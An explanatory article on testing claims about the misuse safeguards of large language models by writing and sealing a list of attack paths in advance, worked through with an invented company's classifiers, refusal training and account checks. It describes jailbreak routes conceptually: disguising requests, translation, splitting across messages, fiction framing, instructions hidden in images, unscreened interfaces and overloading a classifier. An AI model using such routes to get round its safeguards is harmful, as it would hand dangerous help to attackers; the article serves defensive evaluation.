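# Listing attack paths in advance to test the claimed security of AI systems

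## The claim under test and the terms used

Listing attack paths in advance is a way to test whether an AI system's protections hold against a stated kind of attacker. Testers write down every way they can think of to get past the protections, finalize the list before the first trial, try each entry, and record any successful attack that turns up later and was not on the list. The protections discussed here are those around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that run these models want them to withhold help with some tasks, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Users have found many techniques, called jailbreaks, for getting that help anyway.

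The method has no settled name or founding text, and its parts come from several fields. Security engineers draw attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. Nuclear inspectors analyze the routes by which a state might divert material to weapons. Researchers in medicine and psychology preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and analysis plans before they see the data. The rest of the method, including much of its vocabulary, comes from recent evaluations of AI safeguards.

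### An invented example

Suppose a company protects a hosted model with four safeguards, which are the measures it relies on to make its security claim true. New customers go through an account check. An input classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocks those that look dangerous. Refusal training has taught the model to decline forbidden requests, and an output classifier screens its answers before they reach the customer. The company claims that no outsider with 40 hours and $1,000 can obtain a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that makes the model comply with most forbidden requests in a domain.

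The company and the claim are fictitious, but the arrangement is close to what researchers expect of real developers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked argument for a hypothetical assistant with identity checks, refusal training and both kinds of classifier. Its safeguards also include account bans, a cash bounty for reported jailbreaks and daily patching.

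A security claim has the form "no attacker within these limits can bring about this outcome", and both the limits and the outcome need to be defined. The limits are the access, skill, time and money that the company grants the attacker. In the example, an outsider has no help from inside the company and can reach the model only as a customer would. Since the company mentions no limit on skill, its claim covers professional jailbreakers as well as beginners. Clymer and colleagues argue only about a "novice", someone with less than $30,000 and little or no experience in the relevant field of harm. An account ban delays an attacker by hours without necessarily ending the attack, so the delay should count towards the attacker's time. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding to their total the time that a separate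 team needed to get round the identity check. The company could count its 40 hours in the same way.

Whether such a claim is plausible for a real model depends on how much time and money a jailbreak takes. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but that every system tested had still been jailbroken. Seven hours is well within the 40 hours in the claim. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated that their automated toolkit could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI's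 launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost for those two models at no less than an estimated $14,000. That minimum applies to an attacker who follows FAR.AI's procedure, and a different procedure might cost less.

The outcome half of the claim is harder to define than the limits. For Clymer and colleagues, a universal jailbreak must produce the same response that unrestricted access would give. Timm and colleagues count a technique as universal when its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden outcome, exceeds 75% in at least one domain. The invented company follows the second definition. It fixes 100 forbidden requests about biological weapons and counts a technique as universal if it gets useful answers to more than 75 of them. Someone still has to judge which answers are useful, so a success rate means little unless readers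 know which requests were used and who judged the answers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests and had a panel of three models judge the apparent successes a second time.

A dispute in June 2026 showed why the word "universal" matters in a security claim. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it, and the company suspended the model for all users. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the bypass was narrow, that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that a narrow bypass was no reason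 to recall a commercial model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an obvious interest in drawing this distinction, but it is logically sound. The bypass would refute the claim that nobody can get round the safeguards, but not the claim that nobody can obtain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had made neither claim. It expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the invented company's claim is considerably bolder than what a leading developer was willing to say.

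An attack path is a set of steps that together defeat the safeguards. Its description gives the mechanism but not the exact wording. In the example, a path has to get past all four safeguards. An attacker might open an account under a plausible identity, disguise the request so that the input classifier classifies it as harmless, place it in a context that gives the model no reason to refuse, and get the answer in a form that the output classifier does not flag. A variant is one concrete instance of a path, with every detail filled in. Testers run variants. Timm and colleagues started from 67 basic techniques and, after discarding invalid combinations, arrived at more than 100 million variants. When a variant fails, the tester learns something about its path, but other variants of that path may still succeed.

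### One success against many failures

P is the set of all paths that an outsider within the limits could try. The company claims that every path in P fails. A single path that succeeds, in any variant, makes the claim false, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. If testers try a subset T and every path in it fails, the result supports the whole claim only as far as they can also justify a conclusion about the rest of P. They can do this by arguing that T leaves out little or nothing that could work, or by treating T as a sample and drawing a statistical inference from it.

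This asymmetry has long been familiar in computer security. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) showed that observation can establish that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because security concerns events that have not happened yet. The paper also distinguished claims that defences are sufficient from claims that a defence is necessary. A single break-in past the defences refutes a claim that they are sufficient. Refuting a claim that a defence is necessary would require observing that a system without it is secure, which is impossible. The invented company claims that its defences are sufficient, so a test can at least prove it wrong. If the company had also claimed that customers would be unsafe without the account check, no test could have refuted that.

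Herley also pointed out that a system can meet every goal its designers set and still fail, because an attacker steps outside their model. With attacker limits in place, this can happen in two ways. An attacker may exceed the limits, for example by breaking the safeguards after 200 hours, in which case the company's claim still holds, whatever harm follows. Or an attacker may stay within the limits but use a path nobody had thought of, for example one that takes 30 hours and $500, which makes the claim false. A developer can thus make a claim easier to defend by tightening the limits, but this makes it less useful to anyone worried about a patient attacker.

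Every security claim also has a lifetime, according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), because it holds relative to a given system and a given model of attack. That text is about protocols, but the point applies more strongly to AI safeguards, which developers revise constantly. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Failed attacks on the old classifier are weaker evidence about the new one. More encouragingly, *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) borrows from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, the idea that claims improve through counterexamples, since each one exposes a gap between the formal statement and the working system.

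### From a usage policy to a testable requirement

Developers often start from something much vaguer than the company's claim, namely a usage policy. AISI published a process in February 2025 that can begin there. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for the developer:

1. State the requirements that the safeguards must satisfy.
2. Describe the planned safeguards, including those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers away from the system altogether, and those that keep the other measures effective over time.
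3. Gather and document evidence that the safeguards suffice, such as red-team results, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the conclusion that the safeguards satisfy the requirements and will go on doing so.

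The first step matters most for a test by listing. The invented company's policy includes the line "Customers may not use the model to develop biological weapons." This is a rule for customers, so a tester cannot attack it. AISI advises rewriting it to bind the safeguards: "The safeguards must prevent customers from using the model to develop biological weapons." An attack could now show a failure, but the sentence covers every conceivable attacker and leaves open whether one stray answer counts. AISI recommends adding the threat actors and any assumptions, which here are the outsider, the 40 hours and the $1,000. The company then adds its measure of the outcome, useful answers to more than 75 of the 100 fixed requests. These additions narrow the requirement to one that a tester could, with luck, refute in an afternoon if it is false.

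AISI said it expected to update the principles, but as of July 2026 its page for the full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, mentioned no later version. The main follow-up, by Clymer and colleagues, appeared in May 2025 with AISI staff among its authors. It applies all five steps to the hypothetical assistant. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the aim was to connect test results to decisions about release.

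Unlike the invented company, Clymer and colleagues claim that the expected harm from the assistant stays below a threshold. They measure how many forbidden requests each tester fulfils over time, then feed the resulting curves into a model of how much effort would-be attackers are willing to spend. A single jailbreak would shift their estimate without refuting the claim. An estimate of expected harm is closer to what a developer needs to know before a release, but it depends on expert guesses about how many people would try and how soon they would give up. The company's universal claim doesn't depend on these guesses, but it is much easier to refute.

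### List, seal, test, record

For the invented company, testers would first list the attack paths they can find against the four safeguards in combination. They then seal the list, which means fixing it so that anyone can detect later changes. They try each entry in as many variants as they can and give each path up to the full 40 hours and $1,000, because a real attacker might try the right path first. Finally, they record every unlisted path, meaning any attack path that comes to light during or after the test and that no entry covers. An unlisted path that works within the limits refutes the claim, just as a listed one would. It also counts against the list's completeness, which is the share of attack paths within the claim's scope that the list contains and which nobody can measure directly.

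The common alternative is red teaming, in which a developer pays or otherwise encourages people to attack its system and report what they find. It is best called red-team sampling when the attackers, human or automated, try some attacks without claiming to cover all of them. Its great advantage is that a red team can change its plans as it works. It can use adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted in response to the safeguard under test, and drop a plan that isn't working. A sealed list can include a kind of adaptive attack, such as a search that uses the model's refusals as feedback, but it can't specify in advance what the search will find.

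A few years ago, the results of developers' red teaming were hard to interpret, because a reader told that an exercise had found little could not tell what it had left untried. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on the purpose of red teaming. Some exercises looked for a specific danger, such as risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, and others assumed one who could tamper with the training data. Testers short of time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get,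 so harder areas may have gone untested. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of specific findings.

In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they did not conclude that it was useless. Their findings are a reason for caution about replacing red teaming with a list of attack paths.

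The survey predates most of the work described above, so it is unclear how much of its criticism still applies. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) wrote in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that the field still lacked consensus on scope, structure and criteria, but they were repeating the finding and offered no new survey. Their own criticism was that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the larger system around it, which would apply to a test of the invented company that skipped the account check. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, similarly reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. There is also no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, although Anthropic has published a draft that scores cyber jailbreaks on four axes, including breadth.

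The better evaluations have nonetheless become much more explicit. Clymer and colleagues define their attacker, red team and outcome before testing starts. Timm and colleagues publish the categories of technique they draw on, the success threshold and the number of variants they ran, and state that they left out attacks that adapt to a live target. They describe their set of techniques as representative, not exhaustive, so it is still a sample, but readers can inspect the population it came from.

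## How the list of attack paths is built

Testers who only write down the attacks they remember will mostly list attacks that others have already published. Security engineers and nuclear inspectors have developed more deliberate ways to search for paths. These methods were not designed for language models, but the invented company's testers could borrow from each.

### The flaw hypothesis method

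Clark Weissman and Richard Linde developed the flaw hypothesis method in the early 1970s at the System Development Corporation, an American company that tested its clients' operating systems by trying to break into them. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, later described it in four stages. First, the team studies the system's documentation and brainstorms possible flaws. Second, it ranks them and tries to confirm them. Third, it checks whether the same weaknesses exist elsewhere. Fourth, it recommends repairs. The University of California, Davis, still teaches the method, although repair is an optional last step in the slides for *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025).

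To keep the brainstorming focused, Weissman lists ten "flaw generators", or places to look. The first is past experience with similar systems, followed by unclear design, controls that everything else depends on, and badly specified interfaces. Coding errors come last because they follow no logic that could guide a search. The outline of UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) lists only three sources of hypotheses: inconsistencies in the system's interfaces, flaws in other systems, and general models of vulnerability.

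Interfaces are a promising place to look because, as Weissman observes, people dividing up the work on a system seldom make anyone responsible for the point where two parts meet. At the invented company, one team might have built classifiers for typed messages before another team added image uploads. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable weakness that Microsoft's red team found in a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image.

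Weissman's teams recorded each suspicion on a sheet with seven fields. For the invented company, one sheet might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | IF01 |
| Priority | Low chance that the flaw exists, high damage if it does |
| Work factor | Low |
| Source | Product documentation, list of ways to send input |
| Vulnerability | The classifiers may not cover every interface |
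| Attack strategy | Send the forbidden requests through an interface that neither classifier covers |
| Assessment | Blank until the test |

According to Weissman, four people working for six months on a weakly protected system will typically fill in about 1,000 sheets, assess the 400 or so with the highest priority, and confirm 50 to 100 flaws. They make most of these assessments by reading code and documents, because live tests are expensive. They leave the other 600 suspected flaws unassessed, and the flaw on the sheet above might well have been among them, given its low chance of existing. Leaving some unassessed makes sense if the aim is to find as many serious flaws as the budget allows, but it doesn't suit a test of a universal claim, which a single neglected path can refute. The company's testers can therefore use the ranking to decide what to try first, but not to discard entries.

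The length of the list also depends on when people stop writing. Weissman gives five possible criteria for ending a test and says the usual one is running out of money and resources. He quotes a team that found more than twenty flaws in an IBM operating system in less than ten working hours, then kept confirming about one per person per hour until time ran out.

Generalizing from confirmed flaws is the most productive part of the method and the hardest to reconcile with a sealed list. In one test of an IBM system, the team traced a simple coding error to shared library code, which led to more instances of the same flaw. Testers also string several moderate flaws together into a serious one, which Weissman calls "beading". But they make these discoveries during testing, after the list is sealed, so it would make sense for the company's testers to run the whole cycle once on an earlier version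 of the safeguards and add what they learn to the list before sealing it.

### Published taxonomies as starting material

Weissman recommends using past experience, and for AI systems much of it is available in published taxonomies. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its index gives each class of attack an identifier and, for generative AI, groups the classes by what the attacker violates: availability, integrity, privacy, the rules against misuse, or the supply chain.

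The index is broad but gives little detail on misuse, which is the subject of the company's claim. Its only class under misuse is prompt injection, which it also lists under availability, integrity and privacy. Nearly every path against the company's model would fall into this class, so testers would have to draw their entries from the techniques discussed in a separate section on direct prompting. The index also has no class for deceiving an account check, and Vassilev and colleagues do not present their taxonomy as exhaustive.

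Microsoft's red team uses a different kind of scheme, a form to fill in for each attack rather than a catalogue of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack by the system under test, the actor whom the team imitates, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that these exploit, and the impact. For the techniques, the team refers where possible to ATT&CK and ATLAS, the research organisation MITRE's public knowledge bases of attacks on computer systems and on AI respectively. The scheme covers the whole system, so an attack on the account check fits into it easily. It has no component for the attacker's time and money, and the company's testers would have to add one to tell which entries fall within the 40 hours and $1,000.

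The red team's order of work is at least as useful as its form. The team starts with the impact and works backwards to the paths that lead to it, because it has found that this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting from known attack strategies. It also considers what the model can do. A large model may understand requests in an unusual encoding that a small model can't read, so testing the small model with them would probably waste effort. A model's lack of an ability is a better reason to leave out an entry than low priority, since an attacker can't exploit an ability the model doesn't have.

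### Attack trees and minimal cut sets

An attack tree is a more orderly way of working backwards from an impact. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, credits the first "threat tree" to Weiss. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier later introduced the term "attack tree" and popularized the idea. In *Attack Trees* (1999), he argued that "security" means little until one asks from whom and for how long, which is also why the company's claim needs to state limits on the attacker.

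The attacker's goal is at the root of the attack tree. *Attack trees and security assessment* (Mauw, 2016) defines the rest of the tree by repeatedly splitting that goal into subgoals. An AND node requires every subgoal below it, and an OR node requires any one of them. The splitting stops at steps that the testers see no need to divide further.

For the invented company, suppose that the attacker already has an account. Three of the four safeguards remain, and the testers think of two ways to defeat them:

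- Goal: obtain a universal jailbreak (OR)
  - Disguise the requests and answers (AND)
    - Get past the input classifier: 0.1
    - Get past refusal training: 0.1
    - Get past the output classifier: 0.1
  - Use an unscreened interface (AND)
    - Find an interface that neither classifier covers: 0.05
    - Get past refusal training: 0.1

A cut set is any set of steps that together achieve the goal. It is minimal if the attacker cannot leave out any of them. This tree has two minimal cut sets: the three steps of the disguise and the two steps of the unscreened interface. All the steps in the tree together also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, since the attacker could skip some. Each minimal cut set is an attack path, so turning a finished tree into a list is mechanical.

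The term "cut set" comes from fault trees, which engineers use to work out how failures of individual parts combine to cause an accident. Attack trees gained a comparable mathematical basis some years after Schneier's article, which had not formally defined what a tree means. According to Mantel and Probst (2019), researchers criticized the resulting ambiguity. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2006) defines a tree as representing a set of attacks. Each attack is a collection of elementary actions, in which the same action may occur more than once. Two teams could therefore draw different trees for the company and still check whether they had found the same attacks.

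The numbers in the tree are invented. Each is the chance that an attacker could manage the step at some point within the 40 hours and $1,000, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the chances along a path multiply:

- Disguise: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001
- Unscreened interface: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

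The chance that at least one path works is just under 0.006. Testers who overlook the interface would estimate it at 0.001, about a sixth of the true figure. If they instead list both paths but put the first at 0.001 when its real chance is 0.002, they would estimate about 0.006 when the answer is about 0.007. The real chance of the first path would have to be six times their estimate for this error to be as large as the error from omitting the second path.

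Assuming that the two classifiers fail independently is optimistic, however. If the company trained both on the same examples, a disguise that gets past one will often get past the other. In the extreme case, getting past the input classifier guarantees getting past the output classifier, and the first path's chance of success rises from 0.001 to 0.01. Wrongly assuming independence then causes a larger error than omitting the second path. But the testers will try the first path because it is on their list, so they have a good chance of discovering their mistake. If they had omitted the second path, nothing in their plan would lead them to try it.

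In a patent application filed in December 1996, Schneier allowed the values in a tree to be probabilities, costs, times, or marks of "feasible" or "infeasible". Costs or times under an AND node add up, while at an OR node the attacker can choose the branch with the lowest value. If finding the interface takes 10 hours and defeating refusal training takes 20, the second path takes 30 hours and falls within the company's claim. More elaborate calculations soon become impractical. Jürgenson and Willemson devised a way to compute an attacker's exact expected outcome from several values at once, but found that the work grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

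### Searching for paths systematically

An attack tree contains only the branches that somebody thought of. In 2002, Oleg Sheyner and colleagues showed in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* how a computer could find attack paths through a network instead. They used a model checker, a program that explores every state a modelled system can reach and looks for violations of a given rule.

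The analyst first describes which machines on the network can connect to each other, which vulnerable programs they run, and which machines the attacker controls. The analyst then writes each elementary attack as a rule with conditions and effects. For example, an attacker who can reach a machine running a certain vulnerable program gains control of that machine. Next, the analyst states a security property, such as "the attacker never gains control of the database server". An ordinary model checker stops at the first sequence of steps that violates the property. Sheyner and colleagues modified theirs to return all such sequences, combined in one diagram called an attack graph.

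The search is exhaustive only for the system as the analyst described it. Each additional yes-or-no fact in the description doubles the number of possible states, so searching a detailed description takes a lot of computation. The invented company could describe its accounts, its interfaces and the route of each message in this way, and the search would find any interface in the description that leads to the language model without passing through a classifier. But nobody can write down rules that predict which wordings the language model will refuse, so "get past refusal training" would remain a single step that the search cannot break down.

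The International Atomic Energy Agency searches for paths on a much larger scale, using acquisition path analysis to work out how a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. Analysts begin with the state's materials and facilities and trace the processes that could produce weapons-usable material. At each step, they consider whether the state might divert declared material, misuse a declared facility, or use concealed materials or facilities. They estimate how long each plausible path would take and decide what inspectors would need to detect along it. Their work is easier because physics requires nuclear material to pass through certain forms before it is usable in a weapon, and specialists know the main processes that convert one form into another.

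There is no comparable physics of jailbreaks, but the inspectors' distinction between declared and concealed steps suggests a simple exercise for the company's testers. An attacker can either deceive or go round each safeguard, so four safeguards give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 patterns. An attacker who uses the disguise deceives all four. One who uses the unscreened interface deceives the account check and refusal training but goes round both classifiers. Testers who work through all 16 patterns will have to ask whether someone could go round both classifiers, although they may still fail to think of an interface that allows it. Some patterns may match no attack. For instance, refusal training is part of the model, so it is hard to see how a customer could go round it unless the company also offers an older model without it.

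### How finely to divide the entries

The number of entries depends heavily on how finely the testers distinguish attacks. If they distinguish five ways of getting past each of the three filters in the disguise, the list has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 paths. If they distinguish twenty, it has 8,000. Since each path gets up to 40 hours and $1,000, testing the first list would take up to 5,000 hours and $125,000, and the second up to 320,000 hours and $8 million. Testing every individual variant would be infeasible, since Timm and colleagues had more than 100 million.

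Entries that are too broad cause a less visible problem. Suppose the list has one entry called "disguise the request". A tester spends 40 hours translating requests into other languages, without success, and marks the entry as tried. Someone reading the record could conclude that disguises in general fail, although the tester never spread a request over several messages or presented it as fiction. Using the single NIST class for prompt injection as an entry would cause the same problem on a larger scale.

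A workable compromise is to put two attacks in one entry if the same change to the safeguards would stop both. Training the input classifier on more languages might stop translated requests, but it would do little against a request spread over several messages, so these need separate entries. Fifty wordings of one translated request are variants of a single entry. Applying this rule takes judgment, because developers do not always know what a change will stop until they have made it. A classifier may also work well in some languages and badly in others, in which case even "translation" is too broad for a single entry.

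### Merging duplicates

People working separately will describe the same path in different words, and so will a language model asked for a long list. Liang, Mirkovic and Kocoloski (2025) address this problem in *CISAF*, a framework for assessing the security of shared research computing facilities. They tried it on SPHERE, a facility where researchers run computer experiments. *CISAF* is not about AI safeguards, but its 2026 revision includes the full instructions they gave a language model to generate attack paths.

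The model received a description of the facility, a target such as one of its central servers, and three rules. Every path must begin at a point that an attacker can directly access. The model must break each path into steps that each cross one boundary between parts of the system. If two paths use the same physical links, operating system interfaces and network services, the model must merge them, even if their descriptions are worded differently.

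A language model's safeguards have no such physical links to compare, but the company's testers could adapt the rules as follows:

1. Begin every entry with something the attacker limits allow, which here means the access of an ordinary customer.
2. For each safeguard, state whether the path deceives it or goes round it, and by what mechanism.
3. Merge two entries if these answers are the same for every safeguard, and treat any remaining differences as variants.
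4. Delete an entry that consists of another entry plus additional steps, unless those steps make the others easier.

Under the fourth rule, a path that uses the unscreened interface and also disguises the request from the input classifier is not a new entry, because the disguise is unnecessary. It would be a new entry if the disguise also made the model less likely to refuse. The testers should record the rules with the list. Otherwise they could later stretch an old entry to cover an attack they had missed.

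Liang and colleagues also varied the level of detail with the result. After listing the paths, they had the model compare each step with the techniques in ATT&CK, many of which have several sub-techniques. The model collapsed a technique's sub-techniques into one row if the facility's protections covered all of them, and listed them all separately if any was exposed or only partly covered. This keeps the table short without hiding weaknesses. In a sealed list, the testers could enter the sub-techniques from the start and collapse them only when reporting the results.

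It is less clear how far testers can trust a language model with this work. One author reviewed 448 of the model's verdicts on whether the facility was protected against a technique. The reviewer reclassified 124 of the 226 techniques that the model had marked as exposed, but only 5 of the 222 that it had marked as protected. Errors in this direction are better for a list of attack paths, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, while a path wrongly dismissed as harmless may never be tested. But the review depended on one person's judgment, and it covered only techniques on paths already in the table, so it could not show how many paths the model had failed to generate. Liang and colleagues warn that the generated paths may not be exhaustive, and they advise against using a language model for the analysis without human review.

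## How complete such a list can be

People who write their own list of attack paths have the same problem as Liang and colleagues, because they cannot be sure that the list is complete. They might still call it "exhaustive", which could mean three things. The list could contain every path in a formal description of the system. It could assign every conceivable attack to a category, including one called "other". Or it could contain every path publicly known on a given date. The invented company's testers could achieve any of these and still leave out the path that refutes the company's claim.

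### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

A search program like the one Sheyner and colleagues used for computer networks would return every path in the testers' description of the company's system. But if the description covers only the chat window, the program cannot find a path through image uploads. The program also treats "get past refusal training" as a single step, so a list with only two entries could be exhaustive even though an attacker might have hundreds of techniques for that step.

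Categories can cover every attack by definition, as a list with the single entry "any attack" does. The 16 patterns of deceiving or going round the four safeguards cover every attack if "going round" means getting an answer by any means other than deception. Overloading the input classifier until the system stops waiting for its result would then count as going round it. But nobody will try this attack unless someone thinks of it, even though a category covers it. Categories help people think of attacks, but a category for everything else shouldn't count as an entry on a sealed list, because the testers could later say that it covered whatever they had missed.

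A list of published paths is easier for outsiders to check. The testers might set a cut-off date of 1 September and name the journals, preprint servers and forums they searched. Anyone who finds an earlier description of a missing path in those places has shown that the list is incomplete. But the list leaves out paths that jailbreakers have kept to themselves, perhaps to claim a bounty, and paths that somebody discovers after the cut-off date. It may also leave out attacks that depend on details of this company's safeguards. Outsiders had little reason to write about those attacks, but an attacker with 40 hours may have time to work one out.

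The company's claim covers every path within the attacker limits, whether or not anyone has described it. A recent mathematical argument seems to show that some path will always work, however many the company finds and blocks.

### The argument that no guardrails are enough

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists and the lead author of its taxonomy of attacks. In Vassilev's words, it shows that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The proof appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. An earlier version, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts from three assumptions:

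1. The system accepts text prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.
2. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Vassilev argues that there can be no longest one, because anyone could add some harmless text about the weather to it and the result would still be unacceptable.
3. The guardrails work like a proof checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof.

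Vassilev then adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. This version concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is more than n bits long", where x is a blocked prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

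A program could go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt. The program has to store the number n, which takes only about 20 bits if n is a million. If the rest of the code takes, say, 10,000 bits, the whole program is 10,020 bits long. Yet it would output a prompt that, according to the proof it found, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. To avoid this contradiction, the checker must never accept a proof of such a statement when n is large, even though infinitely many of these statements are true.

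This result limits what a checker can prove, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. The proof also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, so it never produces a prompt that gets through. Redefining that set as every prompt that the guardrails ought to block, whether or not they do, would require a perfect filter, because the program in the proof has to go through the set's members and so needs some way to recognize them.

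A set of guardrails that blocks every prompt is also a simple counterexample to Vassilev's proof, because the set is finite and no prompt defeats it. Such guardrails are useless, which suggests that a successful argument would need a premise about which prompts the system has to answer, and Vassilev's proof doesn't have one.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, and Vassilev offers a second theorem for them. Its proof has two cases. In one, programs of n bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt, so the statement about x is always false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't accept the false statement, but the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm. Once n is large enough, only this case is possible, since a program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it. The other case repeats the argument for unlimited prompts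 and has the same gap.

Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. Human language is so ambiguous that people can hide a harmful intention in an effectively unlimited number of ways, while any set of rules is finite. For example, a question about how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The argument fits the evidence from AISI, which had jailbroken every system it tested as of 2025. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of today's models, but the evidence for it comes from testing, and further testing could change that conclusion.

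### What changes when the attacker has limits

Neither theorem limits the attacker's time, skill or money. Even if some prompt defeats any given set of guardrails, the outsider in the company's claim has to find it within 40 hours and $1,000. At one prompt per second, an outsider could send 144,000 prompts in 40 hours. If one prompt in a billion worked and the outsider guessed at random, the chance of success would be about 1 in 7,000. Real attackers do much better than this because they learn from refusals and reuse techniques that worked elsewhere. How much better has to be measured, because proving that a working prompt exists doesn't show how hard it is to find.

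The company needs to be careful with the word "can". The claim makes more sense if it is about what an outsider could realistically find. Read literally, it would be false whenever a working prompt exists, because an outsider could type that prompt on the first attempt by luck, just as anyone could guess a stranger's password. On the realistic reading, a tester who finds a universal jailbreak within the limits still refutes the claim, barring extraordinary luck.

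Vassilev's own advice depends on claims of this kind. He recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. If a developer can reach that goal, a suitably limited claim can be true.

Even with limits on the attacker, such a claim is not easy to verify. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) studies a comparable problem, in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper reads the code to decide whether each may run. One program looks for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, no such number exists. The program passes tests of up to a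 million steps, but nobody knows whether it is safe.

Pérez-Acle proves that no finite set of rules, backed by evidence that a machine can check, will clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. A time limit removes this obstacle, because the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit and observe what it does. But a gatekeeper who is never wrong must run some programs for nearly the whole limit. The difficulty seldom arose in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but this offers little reassurance about security, because attackers deliberately look for the hard cases.

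These results concern programs, so they do not transfer directly to prompts, but the company's testers face a similar situation. The limits of 40 hours and $1,000 make the number of possible attacks finite, so the testers could in principle try them all, but there are too many to do so in practice. Using only 26 letters and the space, an attacker can write about 10^143 different prompts of 100 characters.

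Restricting what customers can enter would bring the list closer to complete than adding entries would. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper that doesn't have to judge every program can still use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Similarly, the company could let customers choose only from 500 approved biology questions. Its testers could then check every possible input, but few people would pay for such an assistant.

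### Defining what counts as a successful attack

Testers also need to know what counts as a path before they can judge what share of paths they have listed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that this is often unclear for language models. They contrast jailbreaks with earlier research on image classifiers, which precisely defined both the permitted attacks and what counted as success. For example, an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier mislabelled the image. For jailbreaks, "harmful" text has no formal definition, and researchers have found no meaningful limit to put on the prompts an attacker may use.

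The lack of a definition causes practical problems. If a user supplies dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. An attack that works on the model may also work on the judge, and the researchers then record a success as a failure. The invented company would have an extreme version of this problem if its testers used its output classifier as the judge. Any answer that got past the classifier would count as harmless, so no attack could refute the claim.

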